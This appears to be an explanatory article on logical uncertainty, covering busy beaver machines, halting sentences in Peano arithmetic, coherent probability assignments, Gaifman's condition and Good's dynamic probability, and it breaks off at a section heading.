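# Logical uncertainty: how agents with limited computation can hold beliefs about what programs will do

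## How can an agent know a program and not know what it does?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person can have the full text of a computer program, understand every line, and still be unable to tell what it will print, because working that out would take more computation than the person can do. Mathematicians are in the same position with an unproved conjecture. The axioms they accept may already settle it, but they have not found a proof or disproof. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Logic alone determines whether that digit is odd, but someone who has to bet on it today can do no better than even odds. People who use ordinary probability theory normally avoid this problem by assuming logical omniscience, which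 means that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein explained the idea with a black box in a 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The box has one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, a long chain of ramps, levers and falling weights, drops the ball into one of the two exits. A reasoner who has no idea which machine is inside has environmental uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which facts hold in the world. Unlimited deduction would not remove it. The reasoner has to open the box, or drop in some balls and watch where they come out.

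Another reasoner has the complete blueprint. She knows the machine and the physics, and could write a program that simulates the whole chain, but the chain is too long for her to follow to the end before she has to answer. She would learn nothing new by opening the box. Her uncertainty is logical because she lacks the computation to work out the result. In the report's abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reproduces, Soares and Fallenstein describe such a reasoner as someone who knows a programming language and a program "without knowing what the program outputs". Most real reasoning involves both environmental and logical uncertainty. A poker player does not know the opponent's cards, which is environmental uncertainty, and may also fail to work out every hand those cards could make, which is logical uncertainty.

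*Logical Induction*, a later paper from MIRI-supported research, contrasts a coin toss with a known program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A reasoner alone in a dark room can change its beliefs about the program by thinking, but it can't learn how the coin fell that way.

Soares had used a similar program in discussing the 2015 report. It searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is less than a googol symbols long. The program takes little code to write. It goes through every possible string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints "proof found" if one is or "no proof found" if it reaches the limit. One of these two outputs is logically impossible, but in 2015 nobody knew which.

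The easiest version of the Riemann Hypothesis, given by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is that the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each integer x greater than 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts its length at 17 million lines of code. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provides the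 complete proof as a single file of 61,570,595,788 bytes, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ symbols. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a rewritten version, posted five days after the original, takes about 76,000 lines.

Any of these is far below a googol, so if Soares's program searches through proofs in Lean's logic, it will print "proof found". The program did not change in November 2026, and nobody ran it. Nobody could have run it for long enough, because an alphabet of a hundred symbols gives 10²⁰⁰ strings of length one hundred, and the search would have to get through all of them before reaching anything longer. People know the output from the Lean file instead. But the answer depends on the rules of proof that the program uses. A search through proofs from a weaker set of axioms is a different program, and the Lean file does not show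 what that program would print.

### Programs, steps and halting

A program is a finite list of instructions, and each time one is carried out, that is a step. A program halts if it eventually stops, and otherwise it runs forever. Mathematicians make this exact with the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that Alan Turing devised in 1936. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* describes a machine with an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. Its state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next.

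Here is a whole program of this kind, with five states. It starts in state A on a tape of 0s.

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
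| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Anyone can run the first few steps by hand. The first four leave four 1s in a row, with the head over the third of them and the machine back in state A. Two steps later, the machine is in state E for the first time, with the head over the leftmost 1. It would halt at once if that cell held a 0, but the cell holds a 1, so the machine continues until it halts at step 47,176,870.

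Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and no five-state machine that halts runs longer. BB(n), for "busy beaver", is the largest number of steps that a halting machine with n states can take from an all-0 tape, so BB(5) = 47,176,870. The values before it are 1, 6, 21 and 107. A reader can't see from the table's ten entries that the machine will run for tens of millions of steps, and one who had to answer after a thousand steps, or a million, would see only that it was still running.

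### How "this program halts" becomes a sentence of arithmetic

An agent needs a language in which to write proofs about a program. A formal sentence is a string of symbols built by fixed grammar rules, so a computer can check whether a string is a sentence. The language of arithmetic has symbols for 0, "the next number after", addition, multiplication, and the logical words "not", "and", "for every" and "there is".

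An axiom is a sentence accepted without proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two of its axioms are that 0 is not the next number after any number, and that different numbers have different next numbers. A few more give the rules for adding and multiplying. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, is a general truth of logic, or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical, though finding one may not be.

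PA has no symbols for tapes or states, so we have to encode them as numbers. At any moment, the full condition of a Turing machine consists of its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape, where only finitely many cells can hold anything but 0. A finite list of numbers can describe this condition, and a single number can encode that list. For example, the list 3, 1, 4 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factoring recovers the list because every number breaks into primes in only one way. A whole run, from the start to the halt, is a list of such conditions, so one number r can encode that as well. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that addition and multiplication are enough to express this coding.

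For a machine M, let Run(r) be the arithmetical condition that the number r encodes a complete run of M, meaning a sequence of configurations that begins with the starting tape, follows M's table at each step, and ends in a halt. The halting sentence of M is "there is a number r such that Run(r)". It is a claim about numbers, like "there is an even prime", and it is true exactly when M halts. Its negation is "for every number r, not Run(r)".

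### What more computing can settle

A bounded agent can take only a fixed number of computing steps before it must answer. People often say that such an agent "could in principle determine" what a program does, but whether this is true depends on the program and on the question.

In principle, an agent can always find out whether a program halts within t steps, for any particular t, by running it for t steps, though this may take more computation than the physical universe could supply. Soares's Riemann search raises only questions of this sort, since the limit on the length of the proof guarantees that the search ends.

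Without the limit, the question is whether the program ever halts. If it does, running it for long enough will show this. We can also turn the run into a proof by encoding it as a number r and doing the arithmetic that confirms Run(r). PA's rules for addition and multiplication are strong enough to carry out any particular calculation, so every true halting sentence has a proof in PA, although the only available proof may be as long as the run itself.

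Running a program that never halts cannot show an observer that it never halts, because after any finite number of steps, the next could still be the last as far as the observer knows. The observer needs a proof to know that it never halts. Many famous conjectures can be stated as the claim that a particular program never halts. One is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which was still open in 2025. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state machine that tests these even numbers in order and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes.

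The Riemann hypothesis has such a form too, though this is less obvious. As *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts, Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers:

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ) for every n ≥ 1

Here σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The two sides are equal at n = 1, and at n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A program that tries each n in turn, and halts at the first one that breaks the inequality, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. bbchallenge's *Cryptids*, a catalogue of machines whose halting depends on a hard mathematical problem, lists a 744-state machine from 2016 that halts only on the same condition, and later versions with 120 and 95 states. Nobody knew whether these machines would halt until November 2026, when the Lean proof established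 that none of them will. Similarly, in 1965 James Randels described a machine that would halt only on finding a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody knew that it runs forever until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

Turing proved that no single program can correctly report, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose there were such a program, H, which always stops and gives the correct answer. Then one could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "never halts", D stops. Suppose D is run on its own text. If H reports that D halts on this input, D loops forever, and if H reports that D never halts, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

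Turing's theorem rules out a single method that decides halting for all programs. Some particular method may still settle any given program, and for many programs this is easy. But suppose PA had a proof of non-halting for every program that never halts. Then we could decide whether any program halts by alternating between running it for one more step and checking whether one more string is a PA proof that it never halts. Eventually the program would halt or we would find a proof. Turing's theorem rules out such a method, so if PA proves nothing false, some programs never halt but have no PA proof that they never halt. Adding axioms helps with some of these programs but never with all of them, as long as a program can list the axioms and they prove nothing false. *Incompleteness ex machina* makes the general point that settling every question of arithmetic would require adding axioms without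 end.

A 372-state machine in the bbchallenge catalogue searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and halts only if it finds one. Gödel proved that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, the machine runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. A stronger theory, such as the set theory in which most mathematicians work, can prove it. But if that theory is consistent, it cannot prove that a similar machine searching for a contradiction in it runs forever.

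An agent could therefore, in principle, answer any question about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. It could also determine whether a program halts if the program does halt, or if the agent's axioms prove that it never does. It could not determine this for the remaining programs, however much time it had.

A bounded agent cannot in general tell whether a program will halt, will provably run forever, or will run forever without any proof that it does. Suppose the agent has run a program for a billion steps without seeing it halt, and has checked a billion strings without finding a proof that it never will. This evidence fits all three cases, since the program could halt on the next step, the next string could be a proof, or there could be no proof at all. A general test that distinguished these cases would decide halting, which Turing's theorem rules out. The program's behavior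 so far is not a safe guide either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state machine, "Skelet #1", that behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop that it never leaves.

For five-state machines, an agent can still do better by using BB(5), because any such machine that is still running after step 47,176,870 will run forever. A modern computer can easily run the machine that halts at that step, but showing that no machine halts later requires proving that every machine still running then never halts. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to 181,385,789 machines by discarding duplicates and tables that differ only in entries the machine never reaches. They then classified every machine with Coq, a proof checker like Lean, and thirteen of the machines needed individual proofs.

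That proof came in 2024, 35 years after Marxen and Buntrock's discovery. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). In 2020, as Blanchard and colleagues report, Aaronson conjectured that the value was 47,176,870. His reason was that thirty years had passed without a better machine, which was sensible evidence but not a proof. No program can list every value of BB(n), because the list would solve the halting problem, and nobody yet knows whether some six-state machines halt.

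### The rules of probability and the Dutch book

A belief like Aaronson's in 2020 was stronger than a guess and weaker than knowledge. The usual way to express this is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Write P(A) for an agent's credence in a sentence A. The basic rules are short:

1. P(A) is never below 0 or above 1.
2. If A is certain to be true, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

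It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and that if B is true whenever A is, then P(B) is at least as large as P(A). For example, an agent must be at least as confident that a program halts as that it halts within a hundred steps, because halting within a hundred steps is one way of halting.

Under a further rule, an agent who learns B and nothing else changes its credence in A to its earlier credence in A given B, which is P(A and B) divided by P(B), as long as P(B) is not 0. Suppose an agent gives 0.3 to a program's halting within a thousand steps, 0.1 to its halting later, and 0.6 to its never halting. It runs the program for a thousand steps and sees no halt. It rules out the first possibility and divides the other two credences by their sum, 0.7, so that they add up to 1. Its credence that the program halts later becomes 0.1/0.7, about 0.14, and its credence that the program never halts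 becomes about 0.86.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, used betting to argue that beliefs should obey these rules. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise, and P(A) is the price at which the agent would either buy or sell it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at its own prices, that together lose it money whatever happens. For example, suppose the agent prices "this program halts" at 0.40 and "this program never halts" at 0.70. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for 1.10 dollars. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets back 1 dollar and loses 10 cents. If the two prices added up to 0.90, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent, and the agent would again lose 10 cents.

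The same thing happens to an agent who prices "halts within a hundred steps" at 0.50 and "halts" at only 0.30. The bookmaker sells the agent the first ticket and buys the second, so the agent starts 20 cents behind. If the program halts within a hundred steps, both tickets pay a dollar and the payments cancel. If it never halts, neither ticket pays. If it halts after more than a hundred steps, the agent loses another dollar. In general, an agent whose prices break one of the three rules is open to a Dutch book, and an agent whose prices keep all three is not. The bookmaker needs to know how the sentences on the tickets are related, but not how the program will behave.

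## Why do the ordinary rules of probability leave no room for this uncertainty?

The rules of probability give credence 1 to whatever is certain, so a lot depends on what counts as certain. For sentences about programs, the usual choice is everything that PA proves. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define a coherent assignment for any theory of this kind. For PA, it is a function P that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 and meets two conditions:

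1. If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The familiar rules about "not A" and about implication follow from these two conditions. The conditions cover every proof in PA, including those too long for anyone to write down.

### Certainty about every program that halts

Take any program M that halts after t steps with output x. Let "M outputs x" be short for "there is a number r that encodes a complete run of M ending with output x". Every coherent assignment gives this sentence probability 1:

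1. As with halting sentences, some number r encodes the run, and PA can confirm by calculation that this run ends with x. So PA proves "M outputs x".
2. By the first condition, P("M outputs x") = 1.
3. M's table allows only one next step from each configuration, so PA also proves that M does not have two different outputs. For any other output y, PA therefore disproves "M outputs y", and P("M outputs y") = 0.

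The argument works for any t because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the record of a computation is a proof of what the computation outputs. Before Marxen and Buntrock found the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, a coherent agent would already have been certain that it halts. If Soares's program searches for proofs in Lean's logic, then in 2015 the agent would also have given probability 1 to "proof found".

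Let M be a program that computes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and outputs 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. M can do this by tightening a lower and an upper bound for pi until they agree up to that digit. The bounds must eventually agree because pi is irrational, so M halts. If the digit is odd, PA proves "M outputs 1", and every coherent assignment gives probability 1 to "odd" and 0 to "even". The probabilities are swapped if the digit is even, so a coherent agent cannot assign one half in either case.

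Someone who gives one half to each answer satisfies P(A) + P(not A) = 1. She breaks the first condition because one of her two sentences is a theorem, but she can't tell which. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives about 1/10 to each of the ten possible values of the same digit. A coherent assignment gives 1 to one value and 0 to the other nine.

The rules also prevent an agent from being certain of the axioms and of each small step but less certain of where a very long chain of steps leads. Suppose P(A) = 1 and P(if A then B) = 1. B can be false only if A is false or "if A then B" is false. Each of these has probability 0, so the probability that at least one of them holds is also 0, and P(B) = 1. Now let A describe the program's configuration at one step and B its configuration at the next. If a coherent agent is certain of the starting configuration and of every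 step, it is just as certain of the configuration after 10¹⁰⁰ steps as after ten, whereas a person doing long division by hand becomes a little less confident with every line.

The betting argument for the rules rests on the same assumption. If someone prices both tickets at 50 cents, a bookmaker who knows only that the digit is odd or even can't profit for sure, but one who has computed the digit can sell her the losing ticket. Her loss counts as certain because the digit could not have been different. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares logic to a tree that grows from the axioms, and notes that anyone who has explored a branch you have not can make a Dutch book against you. To be safe from every such bookmaker, an agent would have to know all the consequences of its beliefs. Whether it is irrational to be open to this kind of loss is a separate question.

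A coherent agent also can't learn anything by computing. If P(B) = 1, then P(A and B) = P(A), so conditioning on B leaves the probability of A unchanged. If such an agent runs the pi program to the end and conditions on the output, its credences don't change, because it had already given that output probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent assignment as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

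### A program that no computable assignment gets right

Perhaps a machine could still store such an assignment, or work out its values on request, however slowly. For P to be computable, there must be a program that takes any sentence and any margin of error and always halts with a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. Suppose there is one. Then we can write another program, d, that does the following:

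1. It constructs its own text and, from that, the sentence "d outputs 1".
2. It runs the program for P until it has a number q within 1/4 of P("d outputs 1").
3. If q is above 1/2, it outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.

The first step uses an ordinary programming trick, though it may look circular. The instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* produces exactly itself. A program can contain a passage that reproduces the program's own text in the same way, and can then use that text in any computation. All three steps end, so d halts, and every coherent assignment gives probability 1 to the output it produces.

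- **If q is above 1/2**, then P("d outputs 1") is above 1/4. But d outputs 0, so PA disproves "d outputs 1", and a coherent assignment would give it 0.
- **If q is 1/2 or less**, then P("d outputs 1") is at most 3/4. But d outputs 1, so PA proves "d outputs 1", and a coherent assignment would give it 1.

P is not coherent in either case. Since P could have been any computable assignment, no computable assignment over PA is coherent.

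This is Turing's argument about halting, with a probability in place of a yes or no. The proof doesn't depend on how P treats any other sentence, so any computable assignment, even an incoherent one, is wrong by at least 1/4 about the program d built from it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to drawing an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. They conclude that we have to choose between a distribution that nobody can compute and one that is inconsistent with the theory.

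A version of this argument applies to agents with a fixed limit on their computation. Suppose a predictor Q takes any sentence and returns a credence within T steps. We can write a program that constructs its own text, runs Q on the sentence "this program outputs 1", and outputs 0 if Q's answer is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the answer is above 1/2, the sentence is false and Q is off by more than 1/2. If the answer is 1/2 or less, the sentence is true and Q is off by at least 1/2. The program halts soon after step T, if not before, because running Q takes at most T steps, and constructing the text and comparing two numbers adds only a fixed number of steps.

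For example, suppose Q can run for a million steps and answers 0.9. The program then outputs 0, so Q is off by 0.9. If Q had answered 0.5, the program would have output 1 and Q would have been off by 0.5, the smallest error any predictor can achieve on the program built from it. A predictor with two million steps could run the first program to the end and predict its output correctly. But someone can build a new program from that predictor in the same way, and the predictor will get that one wrong, so more computing power only changes which programs cause the error.

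This obstacle differs from the one with pi. With enough steps, an agent could compute digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi and be certain of it, and the digit doesn't depend on what the agent predicts. The program d is built around one predictor, so that predictor's performance on d is little evidence of how well it does on programs that don't depend on it.

### Doubt about which numbers are the real ones

Coherent assignments do leave room for some uncertainty, but not about the pi digit. In Andrey Kolmogorov's framework, which mathematicians usually use, an event is the set of possible worlds in which it happens (Gaifman and Snir, 1982, *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*). Two sentences that are true in the same worlds therefore describe the same event and have the same probability. If the pi digit is odd, "the digit is odd" is true in every world where the axioms hold, just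 as "0 = 0" is, so the two sentences must have the same probability.

For sentences of arithmetic, the worlds are models. A model of PA is a collection of objects, with its own 0, "next number", addition and multiplication, in which every axiom is true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. Nonstandard models contain all the ordinary numbers plus objects larger than all of them. Every sentence that PA proves is true in every model.

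*Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964) is the source of the theorem that an assignment P is coherent exactly when there is a way to choose a model of PA at random so that P(A) is the chance that A is true in the chosen model. It is easy to show that choosing a model at random gives a coherent assignment. A theorem of PA is true in every model, so its chance is 1. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, no model makes both true, so the chance that at least one is true is the sum of their chances. Conversely, every coherent assignment arises in this way, as a weighted mixture of complete and consistent answers to all the questions of arithmetic.

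The 372-state machine that searches for a contradiction in PA is an example. Assume that PA is consistent. Then the machine never halts, but PA does not prove that it never halts. By Gödel's completeness theorem, there is a model of PA in which the sentence "this machine halts" is true. In that model, Run(r) holds for some object r that is not an ordinary number, and the "run" it encodes has more steps than any ordinary number. If we choose this model with probability 0.3 and the standard model with probability 0.7, we get a coherent assignment that gives probability 0.3 to the machine's halting.

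A coherent agent can only be unsure of sentences that the axioms of PA neither prove nor refute. Yuan describes this uncertainty as being about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers. It can't be about the digits of pi, because digit number 10¹⁰⁰ is the same in every model. If a program halts, the agent's credence that it halts is already 1, and if PA proves that it doesn't, the credence is already 0. So the agent can only be unsure whether a program halts when the program never halts and PA can't prove it.

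A bounded agent, by contrast, is unsure about the pi digit, even though every model agrees on it. It may have hardly any doubt about the 372-state machine, where the models disagree, because most mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent and would put the chance of a halt very close to 0. It can also change its mind by working out a few more steps, whereas a coherent agent can do so only by accepting something that doesn't follow from its axioms. For instance, Yuan notes that a coherent agent that starts from PA and later comes to believe that PA is consistent discards all the models in which PA is inconsistent. In the example above, its credence that the machine halts would fall from 0.3 to 0.

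### Gaifman's condition

There is something odd about giving 0.3 to the machine's halting. For each particular number r, PA proves by calculation that r does not encode a complete run of the machine. The agent therefore gives probability 0 to "one of the numbers from 0 to n encodes a complete run", for every n, however large. Yet it gives 0.3 to "some number does". A further rule, Gaifman's condition, excludes this:

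P(there is a number x such that F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n))

Equivalently, the probability that every number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers up to n have it. Anyone who thinks that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers will want this rule, because "some number has the property" then means that one of these has it.

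The rule also matters for learning from examples. Let "All" be the sentence that every number has some property, and let "First n" be the sentence that the numbers up to n have it. All implies First n, so the definition of conditional probability gives

P(All given First n) = P(All) / P(First n)

Let All be the claim that every number has some property, and First n the claim that the first n numbers have it. Suppose P(All) = 0.4. If P(First n) falls towards 0.4 as n grows, confidence in All rises towards 1 as the examples come in. If P(First n) falls only towards 0.5, confidence in All never exceeds 0.8, however many examples hold. Gaifman's condition requires P(First n) to approach P(All), as in the first case. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that an assignment must meet this condition to be able to confirm every general hypothesis of this sort. The assignment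 must also start with a credence above 0 in each such hypothesis.

In arithmetic, this attractive rule has a serious drawback. The background is two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of inductive logic, the project of defining how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam's 1956 paper, *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, took up the complaint that the best-known system, Rudolf Carnap's, worked only for extremely simple languages. Putnam demanded that the language be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it must at least include arithmetic, and that the probabilities be accessible to a reasoner. He compared a system of inductive logic to the design of a "learning machine". *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far these demands can be met together, taking "accessible" to mean computable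 or, failing that, as close to computable as possible.

Their central theorem is that a coherent assignment over PA that also obeys Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every false one. For example, if M halts, coherence gives "M halts" probability 1. If M never halts, PA proves for each number r that r does not encode a complete run of M, so P(Run(0) or … or Run(n)) is 0 for every n, and Gaifman's condition makes P("M halts") equal to 0. The assignment is therefore right about whether every program halts, including programs that never halt but that PA cannot prove never halt.

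The next case is a sentence such as "M halts on every input". P already gives the correct 1 or 0 to "M halts on input n" for each n. If M halts on all of them, then "M halts on inputs 0 to n" has probability 1 for every n, and so does the general claim. If M fails to halt on input 12, say, then "M halts on inputs 0 to n" has probability 0 from n = 12 onwards, and so does the general claim. The same reasoning applies to each further "there is" or "for every" at the front of a sentence. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with finitely many of these at the front, so P gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, which leaves the agent with no uncertainty about arithmetic.

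Such an assignment is much further from being computable than an ordinary uncomputable one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to write a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not pick it out, so the sentence would be true if and only if it was false. No formula can define P either, because "P gives this sentence 1" would then pick out exactly the true sentences. By contrast, a formula can define which programs halt, although no program can compute this. Even a hypothetical machine that could look up the answer to every halting question could not compute P. Neither could a second machine that could look up whether machines of the first kind halt, nor any later machine in the series.

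Gaifman and Snir already knew this in 1982, but they were interested in learning from experiments. They added symbols for observable facts to the language of arithmetic, so that a sentence could mean "toss 13 lands heads", and they assumed that pure mathematics was the same in every possible world. They judged how complex an assignment is only by its values on combinations of the observable facts. For a coin that lands heads with chance p, for instance, the probability of a particular list of k heads and m tails is pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ, which is easy to compute if p is. Mercier and colleagues object that the manageable part of the assignment covers no arithmetical sentences, even though arithmetic was the reason for having a rich language in the first place. The approach is reasonable for studying coins with mathematics as background, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a program will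 do, because it already fixes every credence about that at 1 or 0.

### Computable in the limit

Mercier and colleagues therefore consider dropping Gaifman's condition. They show that deleting it from the rules is not enough if "certain" still means "true in every world that contains exactly the ordinary numbers", because the other rules then imply it. One must also return to defining certainty as provability in PA, which gives the coherent assignments of Garrabrant and colleagues. Formulas of arithmetic can define some of these assignments, and the simplest ones that Mercier and colleagues find are computable in the limit.

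A procedure computes something in the limit if it outputs an endless series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody may be able to tell when it has settled. Whether a program halts can be computed this way. The procedure runs the program, outputs "never halts" after each step while the program is still running, and switches to "halts" for good if it stops. For every program, the answers change at most once and end up correct. For the five-state machine, the procedure would output the wrong answer 47,176,869 times before the right one. For a program that never halts, the answer is right from the start, but an observer never finds out that it is final.

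A coherent assignment can be built in the same way. The procedure starts from the axioms of PA and goes through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic. It accepts each sentence unless that sentence contradicts what it has already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. In the end, the collection contains every sentence or its negation, with no contradictions. Assigning 1 to the sentences in the collection and 0 to the rest is coherent. No program can carry this out directly, because a program can't in general tell that a sentence leads to no contradiction. But it can accept a sentence provisionally, keep searching for a contradiction, and if it finds one, switch to the negation and reconsider everything later in the list. Its verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. Its verdict on the second changes at most three times, since the program may have to start again on it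 when the first one changes. The verdict on sentence number n changes at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so every verdict eventually settles.

An agent whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 can't learn anything by conditioning, so Mercier and colleagues take a weighted average of several such assignments. Each assignment starts from PA and a different set of observed facts. The same method can produce the earlier example. One assignment starts from PA and "the 372-state machine halts", with weight 0.3, and the other starts from PA and "it never halts", with weight 0.7.

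They also prove that this is the best possible. No procedure can approach every probability from one side, so that at any moment it gives a correct statement of the form "the probability is at least 0.6". Because P(A) = 1 − P(not A), a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A. Running such a procedure on both sentences would therefore trap P(A) between two bounds that close in on it. P would then be computable, but program d shows that no coherent assignment is computable. Mercier and colleagues prove this in a different way. From a computable coherent P, they build a complete and consistent collection of sentences by repeatedly choosing a sentence or its negation so that everything chosen so far has a joint probability above 0. A program could carry out this construction, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list such a collection.

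Requiring only part of Gaifman's condition does not work either. In a 2014 MIRI report, Will Sawin and Abram Demski considered computable sequences of credences that converge to 1 on every true sentence saying that all numbers have some checkable property, such as "this program never halts". They proved that, under some further plausible conditions, these sequences end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some true sentences at the next level of complexity, which includes sentences like "this program halts on every input".

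Mercier and colleagues think that an assignment computable only in the limit is of almost no use to a finite reasoner. After any amount of computing, the reasoner doesn't know how close its current number is to the final one, or whether it is too high or too low. They don't object to limits in general. Statisticians rely on results that hold exactly only for infinitely large samples, but they often know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. Nobody can supply such a rate for a coherent assignment. If a program could work out how many stages bring the answer within a given margin, we could run the procedure for that many stages and stop, and the assignment would be computable after all.

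Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about the period before the limit. A procedure could give 0.99 to "the digit is odd" for no reason until it had computed the digit, and then switch to the correct 1 or 0. If it treated every halting program this way, it could still be coherent in the limit, but its credences would be worthless whenever anyone needed them. They therefore want further conditions on the credences before the limit. *Logical Induction* also imposes such conditions, and its credences still converge to a coherent assignment, so a procedure isn't useless just because its limit is distant. The verdict of Mercier and colleagues applies to procedures about which we know only the limit.

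They themselves suggest a weaker requirement, under which an agent need not be certain of every theorem. It would have to be certain of B only once it had learned both A and that A implies B. Such an agent could assign probability one half to the pi digit being odd until it had worked through the steps.

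## What can the probability of an already settled sentence mean?

An agent that gives probability one half to "digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi is odd" seems bound to be wrong, because the axioms of arithmetic already settle the sentence. It is also hard to say what the one half measures. For a coin toss, it can mean that the coin could have landed either way, or that about half of a long series of tosses come up heads. Neither is true of the digit, which could not have been different and is the only one in that place.

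The agent can also lose money with certainty. Suppose it will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if a given distant digit of pi is odd. Someone with a faster computer can work out a thousand such digits, buy the tickets that will pay, sell the ones that won't, and make exactly 500 dollars. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the modern theory of personal probability, acknowledged in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if that cost more than the bet could win.

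We can test the answers to this objection on the five-state machine that halts at step 47,176,870. Suppose an agent has the machine's table but has never heard of the busy beaver results. It has run the machine for 10,000 steps without seeing a halt, and can run it for only a thousand more. As in the earlier example of updating, it gives 0.3 to a halt within those thousand steps, 0.1 to a later halt and 0.6 to no halt at all. When the thousand steps pass without a halt, its credence that the machine halts falls from 0.4 to about 0.14. This is further from the truth, even though the agent computed correctly and updated by the standard rule.

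### Probabilities that change through thought alone

The British mathematician I. J. Good thought that a theory of probability should allow for changes like this, and he discussed them in a 1977 paper in connection with computer chess. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from a given position, and both players can see the whole board. Still, a player who has studied the position for an hour has better grounds for an estimate than one who has glanced at it. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking, with no new evidence from outside.

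On this view, a credence is a judgment about a sentence at a particular stage of analysis. The agent's credence is 0.4 after 10,000 steps and 0.14 after 11,000, and the two don't conflict because they belong to different stages. The usual rules of probability require equivalent sentences to have the same probability. Good changed only this requirement, applying it once the agent has noticed that the sentences are equivalent. PA proves that "the machine halts" is equivalent to "0 = 0", but the agent hasn't found this out, so it may give 0.4 to the first and 1 to the second.

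This allows the agent to be uncertain but barely constrains its uncertainty. A chess player whose credence rose from 0.5 to 0.9 after an hour in which nothing relevant came up would also satisfy the amended rules. To say how far a thousand steps of computation should move a credence, we need an account of what those steps change.

### Worlds that the agent has not ruled out

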